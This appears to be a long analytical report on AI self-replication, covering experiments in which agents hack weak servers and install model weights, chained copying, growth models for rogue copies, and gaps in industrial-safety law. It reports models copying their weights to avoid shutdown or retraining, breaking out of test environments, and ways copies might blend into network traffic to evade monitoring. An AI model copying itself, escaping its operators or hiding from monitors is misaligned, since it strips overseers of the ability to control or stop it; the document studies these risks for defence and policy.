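Which version matters depends on who is doing the copying. Somebody who launches a worm can reword the request until the model complies, or retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so a refusal delays them only briefly. Air and colleagues found the Qwen models' refusals inconsistent and easy to get around. A copy several steps down the line has nobody to reword its prompt, so if it refuses, that line of copies ends.

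Palisade had the Claude and GPT agents install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, where the agents could not get at them. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into a poorly secured machine and set up another developer's model. The resulting copy is much worse at the task than Opus 4.6. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse.

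The rise from 6% to 81% between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is still striking. Anthropic released the two models nine months apart, in May 2025 and February 2026, and Palisade tested both in the same series of experiments, so a change of test cannot explain the difference. Opus 4 gained full control of the machine in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and had a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, and had a working copy in 29. Opus 4 could already break in, but Opus 4.6 was much better at the long, intricate task of installing a large model on an unfamiliar computer. Because the break-in was easy for both, the comparison cannot show whether Opus 4.6 would do better than Opus 4 against a well-defended server.

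The targets were deliberately weak. Each website had a single flaw that was easy to exploit, with no firewall for web traffic and no system for detecting intruders. Each also held login details for the underlying machine, which Air and colleagues concede is rare on real websites. The prompt gave the agent the target's address, and the target had a suitable graphics processor. An agent on the open internet would have to find machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. Air and colleagues did not test this search, but they think it is probably the main obstacle at present.

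In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Watkins, an outside expert, also argues that moving a full language model across a company network is nothing like moving a small worm. He says a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too much hardware. He is more worried about criminals using agents to speed up the attacks they already carry out. His argument is persuasive for the largest models, but less so for Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one GPU.

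### Copies that make copies

A single copy made on command shows little, since a person could have made it more easily, so Palisade tested whether the new copy could make another. In one series, the researchers saved the machine that an agent had set up and started the next attack from it, repeating this with a different flaw each time. With refusals excluded, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

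On those figures, a line of copies that gets one attempt per step completes all three about once in a thousand tries. Refusals would make this rarer still. The model refused none of the 114 runs at the second step but 327 of the 421 at the third, where it produced only six working copies. However, a copy could in principle make more than one attempt, and most of the failures came after the agent had gained control of the target. Air and colleagues say these failures typically happened because the agent ran out of room for its record of the work or because a file transfer timed out. Better harnesses could reduce both problems.

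Palisade also let one chain run unattended. It rented four machines from different companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, put a different security flaw on each of the last three, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its own weights and harness, passed on the prompt and started the new copy, which did the same to the third machine. Palisade stopped the experiment after 2 hours and 41 minutes, when the chain had produced three copies, at an average of a little under an hour each. The last copy was working and could have continued the chain.

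This is the clearest demonstration so far that an AI system can pass its own weights from host to host without help. It is only one chain, though, so it doesn't show how often such copying would succeed. The researchers had also arranged for the next target to appear under the same name at every step, or the first copy would have had to search for its next target.

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto reported a worm that spread through a test network of Linux, Windows and household devices by exploiting common weaknesses. It ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over instead of using a commercial AI service, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing and no AI company could have cut it off.

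### Fifteen television boxes

Watkins's objection and the shortage of suitable servers matter only if a copy needs a data-centre graphics processor. In October, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous uses of AI models, questioned whether it does. Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be "months away" from copying themselves across badly secured household electronics.

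The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes at about $55 each and split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters, across all of them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, or about 1,400 tokens (roughly a thousand English words) an hour, which is slow for agents because they use many tokens. Nairametrics (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that a replicator running at about 0.3 tokens per second would need one to two days to spread to another host. One copy of this model also occupied 15 devices, so it would have to capture 15 more to reproduce once.

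The remaining question is whether a model can do the work. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which matters because household devices vary. In another test, instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes that earlier instances had left for them. Their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The weights had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the notes. This resembles the prompt-and-harness replicators described earlier, and it means that an exact copy of a model's weights can outperform its predecessor.

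Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps one at a time but made mistakes over the whole sequence. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten only 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes all ten 60% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden new ability.

Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the study to complete the whole chain. The test used eight simulated Android devices behind a firewall. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of its five trials. The devices did not ask for a password, so the model needed little hacking to get in, and Anthropic describes the results as an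 upper bound on what would happen in the real world.

GLM-5.2 also seems not to have copied itself. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) says that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. The article is partisan and accuses Anthropic of building a case against Chinese models, but this claim is plausible because GLM-5.2 is far too large for a television box. If it is correct, the test has the same gap as Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT, in which a capable model installed a less capable one and nobody showed that the less capable one could continue the copying.

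In Anthropic's forecast, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's level in the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and say that small replicators "may be possible soon after". The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026), turns this into the stronger claim that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. For Anthropic's forecast to come true, a model small enough for cheap devices would have to complete the chain on the same eight unprotected machines. To replicate outside the laboratory, it would also have to cope with passwords and with running at less than one token per second.

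As of October the forecast was an extrapolation, and it could be wrong in either direction. Small models have improved quickly: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced working copies in 13% of Palisade's runs, while its same-size predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, never did. But five trials of GLM-5.2 give only a rough idea of the level that small models have to match, and more capable models do not automatically run faster on cheap hardware. Saxton quotes the researchers as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

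### What systems do without instructions

In all of these tests, the system was told to replicate or spread, so the results are evidence only about capability. There is less evidence about whether systems tend to do this without being told to, and it is harder to interpret.

Some models have tried to copy themselves without being told to when experimenters gave them a reason. Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task in which they would find signs that people intended to shut them down. In some trials, the agent copied itself elsewhere so that it could continue. In a 2024 study that Air and colleagues also cite, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took opportunities to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

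Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure at work and had access to a cluster of servers. This may be the least alarming of the three results, although it sounds the most alarming, because starting more instances is a normal response to a heavy workload on a cluster. A human administrator might well have done the same. The copying could still get out of control, but it need not involve any wish to survive.

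These experiments show that certain circumstances can prompt a model to copy itself, but not how often those circumstances arise in ordinary use, since the researchers created them for the tests. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts, even as its measurements of capability rose twelvefold. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate. They worry about the direction of training, because developers reward agents for finishing increasingly long tasks, and an agent that is shut down halfway does not finish. This is a theoretical reason to expect a propensity to replicate, but a well-trained agent might equally learn that accepting a shutdown is part of the job.

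In October 2026, the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguished between breaking in, breaking out and full escape, which helps to separate the real incidents from the experiments. An agent breaks in when it enters a system it has no right to use. It breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment its operator has put it in. To escape fully, it must also keep running somewhere the operator cannot reach, which means having its weights, or a working substitute, on another host.

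OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout, and OpenAI could stop them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Getting out of the test environment took little effort because, according to Nairametrics, a configuration error had given the models internet access they were not supposed to have. In Palisade's chain, by contrast, the copies had their own weights and no longer depended on the machine they came from, as a full escape requires, but they ran on computers that Palisade had rented for them and acted on its instructions.

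Nobody appears to have documented a full escape. O'Reilly said after Palisade's experiment that, as far as he knew, no one had used a self-copying language model in a real attack. How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly people have looked. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found the three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth. That break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, even though it had the records all along. It has since widened the search to about 481 million records. If a model were stolen or downloaded, its developer would have no such records to search.

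## How fast could the number of copies grow, and what would hold it down?

Each copy in Palisade's chain made only one more, so the chain grew by about one copy an hour. If every copy kept making copies, the number would rise much faster, until suitable computers ran out or people removed copies more quickly than new ones appeared. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for infections, which requires only the rate of spread, the rate of removal and the number of available hosts.

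### Births, removals and hosts

Suppose that each copy makes new copies at an average rate of b per day. Copies also disappear at an average rate of d per day, because owners wipe their devices, hosting companies close accounts or the software crashes. A population of N copies then grows by

(b − d) × N copies per day

If each copy makes b new copies per day on average, and copies are lost at a rate of d per copy per day, an average copy lasts 1/d days and makes b/d copies in that time, a ratio called the reproduction number. If it is above one, the population doubles every 0.693 ÷ (b − d) days, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If it is below one, the population dies out, however large it was at the start.

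Growth slows as hosts fill up. If K hosts could each hold one copy and N of them already do, a copy that picks its targets at random finds a free one only a fraction 1 − N/K of the time. The population levels off at

N = K × (1 − d/b)

With a reproduction number of 2, for example, copies end up on half of the suitable hosts.

Anthropic estimates that a slow replicator on household devices takes one to two days to reach each new host, which suggests a doubling time of about 1.5 days if nobody removes any copies. This gives b = 0.693 ÷ 1.5, or 0.46 per day. Growth also depends on how long an average copy survives.

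| Average time before removal | Reproduction number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.46 | The number halves about every 1.3 days |
| 2.2 days | 1 | The number stays level |
| 3 days | 1.39 | The number doubles about every 5.4 days |
| 10 days | 4.6 | The number doubles about every 1.9 days |

If copies survived two days longer, a population that would otherwise die out could grow from one copy to 100,000 in three months. With a reproduction number of 1.39, it would level off at 28% of the suitable hosts.

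The ten-day row is there because Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time that companies take to detect an intrusion. Households have no security staff, but their internet provider can act. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), quarantine by a provider cleared 92% of infections with Mirai, an older program that hijacked household devices, within 14 days. At a steady pace, that means an average survival of 5.5 days and a reproduction number of 2.6, which is still well above one. (The true figure would be lower, since a device in quarantine cannot infect others while it waits for its owner to clean it.)

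These formulas describe averages, and a small population can die out by bad luck. If the chances of copying and of disappearing are constant over time and the same for every copy, the descendants of a single copy eventually die out with probability d/b, which is 72% in the three-day case. With ten independent starting copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is 4%. Somebody who launches a worm can easily start with ten copies or a thousand, but a system that escapes by itself may get only one chance.

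### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade published a simulator that gives a much more alarming estimate. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it uses the copying times and success rates from Palisade's experiments, lets every copy attack further machines, and assumes unlimited targets. With the results for Claude Opus, it projects 13,000 copies after twelve hours.

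This is one doubling every 53 minutes. At that rate there would be 169 million copies after a day and about 2.2 trillion after a day and a half, or more than 250 for every person alive. These figures assume that growth never slows because there are always more targets.

Palisade presents the figure as an upper limit. The simulator's value of b comes from weak targets at known addresses, so that value leaves out the search for targets and most of the difficulty of breaking in. The simulation also assumes that every later copy does as well as Opus 4.6, but the copies Opus installed were of a weaker Qwen model, so nobody has produced such a population. Each copy in Palisade's tests ran on two H100 cards, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000 cards.

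The simulator shows how little time defenders would have if targets were plentiful. When the number of copies doubles every 53 minutes, the reproduction number falls below one only if the average copy survives for less than about 76 minutes. Air and colleagues also write that copies could appear faster than people can find and remove them by hand.

Growth was slower in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), the University of Toronto study mentioned earlier, which tested a worm that had no prior information about the network or its weaknesses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in fifteen seven-day runs of this experiment, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the network's 33 machines. If the growth rate was constant, the number of copies doubled about every 1.6 days, though it may well have risen quickly at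 first and then stalled as the easy targets ran out. This network was deliberately vulnerable too, so even the slower rate is probably faster than the worm would achieve on an ordinary network.

### Copies that pay rent

A copy can also get hardware legally, by renting it. At two dollars an hour, the upper end of the price given earlier for a card that can run Qwen3.6-27B, a copy that runs all month costs

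$2 × 730 hours = $1,460

Suppose each copy earns $1,606 a month, or $2.20 an hour, which is 10% more than it costs, and the whole surplus is spent on renting more cards. Ten copies could then afford an eleventh after a month. At 10% growth a month, the number of copies doubles about every 7.3 months, and ten copies would take about eight years to become 100,000. For the number to double every month, each copy would have to earn $2,920 a month. A copy of the larger Qwen model, running on two H100 cards at up to eight dollars an hour, would have to earn up to about $6,400 a month for a 10% surplus.

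Removals matter even more here than on captured devices, because growth is so slow. If hosting companies closed a tenth of the accounts each month, the population would shrink by 1% a month (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

Earning $2.20 an hour may be hard for a copy, even though a human freelancer in most rich countries would charge far more. Anyone can download the same model, rent the same card and offer the same work under their own name. Competition should push the price of the work down towards the cost of the computing, leaving little surplus for a copy that also has to hide. More capable models could earn more, but their lawful operators would compete for the same customers and cards. Fraud might also earn more, but it would lead to more closed accounts.

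A copy also has to keep a server once it has one. Outside the laboratory, steady access to servers and the money to pay for them are considerable obstacles, according to the Albanian news site Albeu, which relayed a TechCrunch report from December 2026. Hosting companies usually ask for a means of payment, and some check the customer's identity. This is consistent with AISI's tests, in which models had trouble with identity checks and lasting copies.

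Hosting companies' checks are only as strong a barrier as the weakest company's, since a copy that fails one company's checks can try another's. A person can also remove the barrier completely by lending the agent an account and some money. The checks therefore hold back a system that escapes on its own more than one that somebody launches on purpose.

Those who doubt that cost would limit copying usually argue that a copy can use hardware someone else pays for. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* concludes that cost is not an absolute barrier, because a system might use compromised machines and because Anthropic's television boxes showed that a model can run outside a data centre. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of new technologies. He argues in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency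 among doomsday scenarios* that an agent could run on an outside company's hardware, either by paying for the service or without the knowledge of the people who pay. There is a small precedent. According to Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

The reply is correct that stolen hardware avoids rent, but using it also raises d. The owner of a captured machine may notice that it has become slow and wipe it, whereas a hosting company has good reason to leave a paying customer alone.

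Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside a system already built to run powerful models. An AI company's own data centre has the chips, weights and software in one place, and a program running there doesn't have to pay to use them. If staff noticed the number of copies growing, they could easily stop it because the company owns every machine, unless some copies had already reached hosts elsewhere.

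### Hardware that is too small or too slow

Outside data centres, memory limits what most devices can run. In *Import AI 432*, Clark (October 2025) discussed a prototype of malware that used a language model on the victim's own computer. Its developer said the technique was limited to high-end workstations and a new class of PCs with dedicated AI hardware, and Clark called this a meaningful constraint for now.

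Very small models fit on cheap devices, but they are poor agents. Saxton ran a Google model with one billion parameters on a small computer with 4 GB of memory that controls part of his house. He gave the model a list of three devices it was allowed to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model like this would struggle to break into a server.

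Splitting a larger model across many devices gets around the memory limit, as Anthropic showed with its television boxes, but each copy then occupies many hosts. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices controlled by one operator), has infected more than two million devices, most of them Android television boxes. At fifteen boxes per copy, a replicator that took over all of Kimwolf would have room for about 133,000 copies. But each copy would produce less than half a token per second, and would probably be slower than in the laboratory, because the boxes would have to work together over home internet connections.

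The limit on copying speed is weaker than it appears. Findley (2026) ran the same Google model that Anthropic split across its machines, and got about five tokens per second on thirteen-year-old hardware. If copying time depends only on the speed of the model, Anthropic's one to two days per host would fall to 1.5 to 3 hours on such a machine. To stop the population growing, defenders would then have to remove copies within about three hours on average, instead of 2.2 days. Real copying would speed up less, because file transfers would take just as long.

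But Findley got the software to work on the old processor only after Anthropic's Claude read the code and found a way around the fault. An agent running on a small model would have to make this kind of repair itself, and a strong model could do it only if it were already on the machine. More old computers could therefore serve as hosts than their age suggests, but the models small enough to run on them could not use all of them.

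### Noise on the network

The best-known objection to Palisade's results concerns the size of the files. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security expert quoted earlier, told The Guardian that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine is "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain", as Futurism reports. He compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the results to look far less scary in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

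His figure is fair, since Palisade's larger Qwen model took about 119 GB. In terms of the growth model, he means that noisy copies would survive so briefly that the reproduction number would stay below one. Air and colleagues accept part of this, listing large transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors, newly started model servers and network scanning as signs defenders could look for.

O'Reilly is probably right about ordinary office networks, where nobody has a reason to send 100 GB to a web server. But the machines that can run a large model are mostly in places where people routinely transfer large models, and Air and colleagues point out that a copy's transfers would look much like normal work there. Their agents also used several methods of transfer. In a minority of successful runs, the agent chose, unprompted, to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them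 from the attacking machine. On a network monitor, that looks like a developer downloading a model.

Smaller models weaken the objection further. A 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 13.5 GB is about a seventh of the size O'Reilly had in mind. Sending it over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second takes an hour and a half, and few households would notice. Agents that copy only their text files, as in *Personality Self-Replicators*, avoid the large transfer.

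### Patches and rivals

Patching reduces K, the number of hosts that a copy can use. It works very well against an ordinary worm, which has a fixed set of exploits and stops spreading once enough owners have fixed the flaws it relies on. The Toronto worm was harder to stop this way because it read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that had come to light after its model's training ended. Such a worm could use the same notices that owners use to fix their systems, so the outcome depends on whether owners patch a flaw before the worm exploits it. Large companies can often install a patch within days, but the maker of an unbranded television box may never issue one.

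Having many copies also helps the worm with difficult targets. The Toronto researchers, quoted by Clark, explain that when a machine resists one copy, other copies try again with a different line of reasoning. This is the effect of repeated attempts described earlier, and it has the same limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that patching, isolating infected machines, dividing networks into separate parts and cancelling stolen passwords would still break the worm's routes.

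Competition from other malware will probably slow growth on the devices that are easiest to infect. Cheap, badly secured devices already have malware on them, as the size of the Kimwolf botnet shows. The criminals who control such a botnet have a commercial reason to keep newcomers out, and Mirai removed rival programs from the devices it captured. A language model is at a disadvantage because a share of a 26-billion-parameter model takes up much of a television box's memory and processor, whereas ordinary malware is small and can run there for months without spoiling the picture. But a capable agent might also learn to remove its rivals, so defenders cannot rely on competition to slow growth.

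### A scenario for November 2026

In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, Ånestrand (2025) imagined about 100,000 rogue AI systems at large by November 2026, a forecast whose date has now arrived. The scenario is an offshoot of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's story about rapid AI progress. The first wave starts in mid-2026, after a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. People launch many of the systems on purpose and give some of them cryptocurrency to start with. By November, 70% of the systems are trying to earn money, 20% engage in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are trying to cause destruction. The number of systems rises to about a million in early 2027.

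In the growth model, if people had launched a thousand systems in June, the number would have had to multiply by 2.5 every month to reach 100,000 in November. A copy that rented one card at two dollars an hour would have had to earn about $3,700 a month and never lose its account. Stolen hardware or many more launches would make 100,000 easier to reach.

No such case has come to light. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical in October. According to Albeu's account of the TechCrunch report in December, engineers had so far contained incidents by switching the models off. Several large American organisations had computer failures in November, and the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said an acquaintance in the technology industry suspected "superintelligence". IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more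 ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug, and no evidence of malicious activity.

The true number of copies may not be zero, because a handful that paid their bills could pass for ordinary customers. But 100,000 copies on rented cards would spend about $146 million a month, and in Ånestrand's scenario 3,000 of them would be trying to do damage. Someone would very likely have noticed, so his number was almost certainly far too high for the date, although he offered the scenario to start a debate and not as a precise prediction. He was closer on capability, since by May 2026 open-weight models could copy themselves onto easy targets. The later steps have proved harder than he imagined, or few people have tried them.

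Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a new date in September 2026, when he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne instead blames the Hugging Face attack on negligence, and Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do in a badly secured test environment. A more basic problem with using the attack to forecast growth is that OpenAI started every one of those agents, so the attack doesn't measure how fast copies would reproduce or how long they would survive.

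## Which assumptions of industrial-safety regulation does copying break?

A population of copies grows more slowly if someone removes them quickly, and industrial-safety regulation makes someone responsible for jobs like this. A chemical company, for example, must know what it stores, keep it contained and be able to prove both to an inspector. According to the fourth premise of the argument about mass copying, such rules are based on assumptions that do not hold for copies. How far this is true depends on who runs the copies, and some of the assumptions have never fully held in industry either.

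### Ten tonnes of chlorine

The European Union's main law on major chemical accidents is *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III after an Italian town that a nearby factory contaminated with dioxin in 1976. An operator's duties depend on how many tonnes of a dangerous substance are on the site. For chlorine, a site becomes lower-tier at 10 tonnes and upper-tier at 25. Waterworks often buy chlorine in one-tonne drums, so a waterworks with no other dangerous substances has no duties under the directive with nine drums, becomes lower-tier with the tenth, and becomes upper-tier with the twenty-fifth.

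An operator with several dangerous substances adds them up as fractions of their thresholds. The directive applies if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

where q is the number of tonnes present and Q is the threshold for that substance. Six tonnes of chlorine and ten tonnes of bromine are each below their lower thresholds of 10 and 20 tonnes. But 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so a site with both is lower-tier.

The operator of a lower-tier site must tell the authorities its name and address, which substances it has, how much of each, and what it does with them. It must also write and carry out a policy for preventing major accidents. For an upper-tier site, the operator must add a safety report showing that it has identified the possible accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. It must submit this report before a new site opens and review it at least every five years, or sooner after an accident or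 when new facts justify it.

The American standard on process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992 and protects workers. It applies to processes with at least 1,500 pounds (680 kg) of chlorine, which is less than one of those drums holds. The employer must analyse what could go wrong in each process, inspect the equipment, train the staff and investigate incidents, including near-catastrophes. It must also review every change to a process in advance, except the replacement of a part with one that meets the same specification.

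Britain relies heavily on the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In 1988 explosions and fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator be required to produce a safety case. Under regulations made in 1992, and the 2015 version now in force, an operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case. The operator must identify the dangers of its own installation and convince a sceptical reader that they are under control. This makes the method attractive for new technologies, for which nobody has yet written detailed rules.

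### Machines and products

For machines and consumer products, the main duties fall on the manufacturer, which no longer has the product after selling it. As of December 2026, a 2006 directive still covers machinery in the EU, and a new regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Under both, the manufacturer must assess a machine's risks before selling it, remove as many as it can through design, add guards against those that remain, and warn users about any that the guards don't eliminate. Most machines must have an emergency stop. The new regulation expressly treats software as a safety component if it performs a safety function.

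Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a manufacturer whose consumer product turns out to be dangerous after sale must warn buyers and the authorities and, if necessary, recall the product. The manufacturer must contact every buyer it can identify and offer a remedy, such as a repair or a refund.

People injured by a defective product can also claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. Qwen3.6-27B came out in April, so it comes under the old directive. The new directive might not cover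 even later open-weight models, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear whether that exemption covers a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services.

The new directive would not have helped Hugging Face in July even if it had applied then. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under it, and most of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. A company in Hugging Face's position has to rely on other law, such as negligence.

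### Who, where and how much

Seveso III defines the operator as any person or company that operates or controls the site. A company that runs its own copies clearly fits this kind of definition. OpenAI was the operator of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even before it noticed what they were doing. Responsibility is harder to assign if one company's agent uses a second company's model in a third company's data centre. But chemical companies also use contractors, and the directive lets national law treat anyone who has been given decisive power over how a site runs as its operator.

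When a model's weights are public, everyone who runs a copy is its operator. Nobody has a list of these people, and an inspector would have little reason to visit most of them. The rules could still apply to each person separately, but no one would be responsible for all the copies together.

Copies that spread without authorisation have no operator who could carry out an operator's duties. A definition based on control, read literally, might include the owner of a hijacked television box, but a household cannot realistically write an accident-prevention policy for software it doesn't know about. The AI system cannot be the operator either, because an operator must be a natural or legal person.

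Seveso III requires operators to include the full address of the site in their notification. An AI company can provide the addresses of its data centres, but it can move copies between them far more easily than a chemical company can move chlorine between plants. Public weights may be on any disk in the world. Palisade's experimental chain spread across four countries in under three hours, and a population that spread the same way would involve a different authority in each country.

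The directive does allow for an accident at one site setting off another, which chemical engineers call a domino effect. Authorities have to identify groups of sites whose "geographical position and the proximity" make this more likely, and the operators must then share information. For a copy of an AI system, however, the equivalent of neighbouring sites is every machine it can reach over a network, some of which may be on another continent.

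The amount of hazard is also difficult to measure. In the fraction q/Q, q is the number of copies an AI company is running, which the company can report once somebody has decided whether fifty agents that share one set of weights count as one copy or fifty. But nobody knows Q, the number at which copies of a particular model become dangerous. Q would also depend on the harness, since OpenAI's tests after the July incident showed that the harness and instructions can change the risk of an attack more than a hundredfold.

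Regulators can cope with differences of that size if they understand them. Seveso III has four entries for ammonium nitrate, a chemical used in fertiliser and explosives, and the lower threshold ranges from 10 tonnes for certain reject material to 5,000 tonnes for some fertilisers, a factor of 500. Chemists can test which kind a sample is, whereas a test of what an AI system can do may be out of date once someone publishes a better harness.

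A count of running copies would also be a poor guide to the number running the next day, since a single weight file can become thousands of copies as soon as hardware is free. Seveso III offers a partial solution. It requires operators to count both the substances on site and those that could foreseeably form if the operator lost control of a process. An AI regulator could likewise count the copies that a company's hardware could hold, rather than those it is running. This would work reasonably well for large data centres but not for public weights, because the relevant hardware would include every suitable graphics card that anybody owns.

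### Growth, shutdown and recall

Twenty-five tonnes of escaped chlorine could kill many people, but the amount would not grow, and the wind would gradually dilute it. Some industrial hazards do grow on their own. Fires spread, and the heat from a chemical reaction can make it run faster and faster. Engineers contain these dangers partly by limiting how much fuel is on the site. For self-replicating AI systems, the fuel is other people's computers, and the operator of the first copy has no control over how many of those there are.

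In a company's own fleet, the number of copies normally rises only when the company starts more. Public weights do not copy themselves either, although nobody can recall them. Only unauthorised copies can both multiply on their own and return after someone removes them. Rules on infectious organisms and computer worms already deal with dangers that multiply, so the gap in factory and product law may not extend to the law as a whole.

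An emergency stop is useful if stopping the machine ends the danger, but in industry it doesn't always. A chlorine factory that stops production still has tanks full of chlorine. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and three reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011 because a tsunami had knocked out the cooling. A copy of an AI system does nothing when it isn't running, so shutting down the copies a company runs itself can be very effective.

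A shutdown mechanism still has to work when someone needs it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system that OpenAI introduced in November to stop any research job within 35 seconds of an order. Two months earlier, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* (2026), a training run had failed to stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

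Shutting down the copies also doesn't undo what they have already done. Some of the agents in the July incident left small programs behind. A company may also have used a misbehaving model to write or grade training material for another model. In September OpenAI recommended that developers be able to trace such uses, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, 2026).

People who download a model can switch off their own copies but nobody else's. When copies spread by themselves, even an almost complete shutdown may not last. Suppose there are 100,000 copies, their number doubles every 5.4 days, and defenders remove 99.9% of them in a day. If nothing else changes and hosts are plentiful, the remaining 100 copies grow back to 100,000 in about 54 days.

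A recall works only if the manufacturer knows which units are dangerous and the owners find out and act. A company that runs a model on its own servers hardly needs a recall, because it can replace the model for all its customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version and ask everyone to delete the old one, but the people most likely to misuse the old version would keep it. The owner of a captured computer does not know that a copy is running on it, and so would not know to delete it.

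Ordinary recalls also miss many units, since some buyers never see the notice and others ignore it. But the missed units do not multiply, so a recall that reaches half the owners removes roughly half the danger. Removing half the copies in a growing population of AI systems sets it back by only one doubling.

### Identical faults and short records

Seveso III's summation rule treats danger as roughly proportional to quantity. Copies of an AI system break this assumption even when one company runs them all in its own building, because they can pool their discoveries or all fail at once. The American standard's exemption for like-for-like replacements makes sense because an identical part normally brings no new danger, but adding a thousand copies of an AI system might bring new danger because they are identical.

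Safety law already deals with identical faults. In product law, a design defect is a fault that every unit has because the design is wrong, rather than a mistake in making one unit. For example, the Japanese company Takata sold airbag inflators whose propellant broke down in heat and humidity, so some burst and threw metal at the people in the car. Carmakers had to recall tens of millions of vehicles. The inflators burst one at a time over many years, mostly because each needed a long period in a hot, damp climate and then a crash. By contrast, an operator can send a faulty instruction to every copy of an AI system within a minute.

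Engineers also have methods for calculating with shared faults. In one of the simplest, which dates from work on nuclear power stations in the 1970s, they assume that a fraction β of a component's failures also affect its backup. If each of two components fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this gives about one in 10,000. If the failures were independent, the figure would be one in a million. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the first term, so making each component ten times more reliable makes the pair only ten times more reliable, rather than a hundred. It is often better to reduce β by using two different designs or keeping the components apart.

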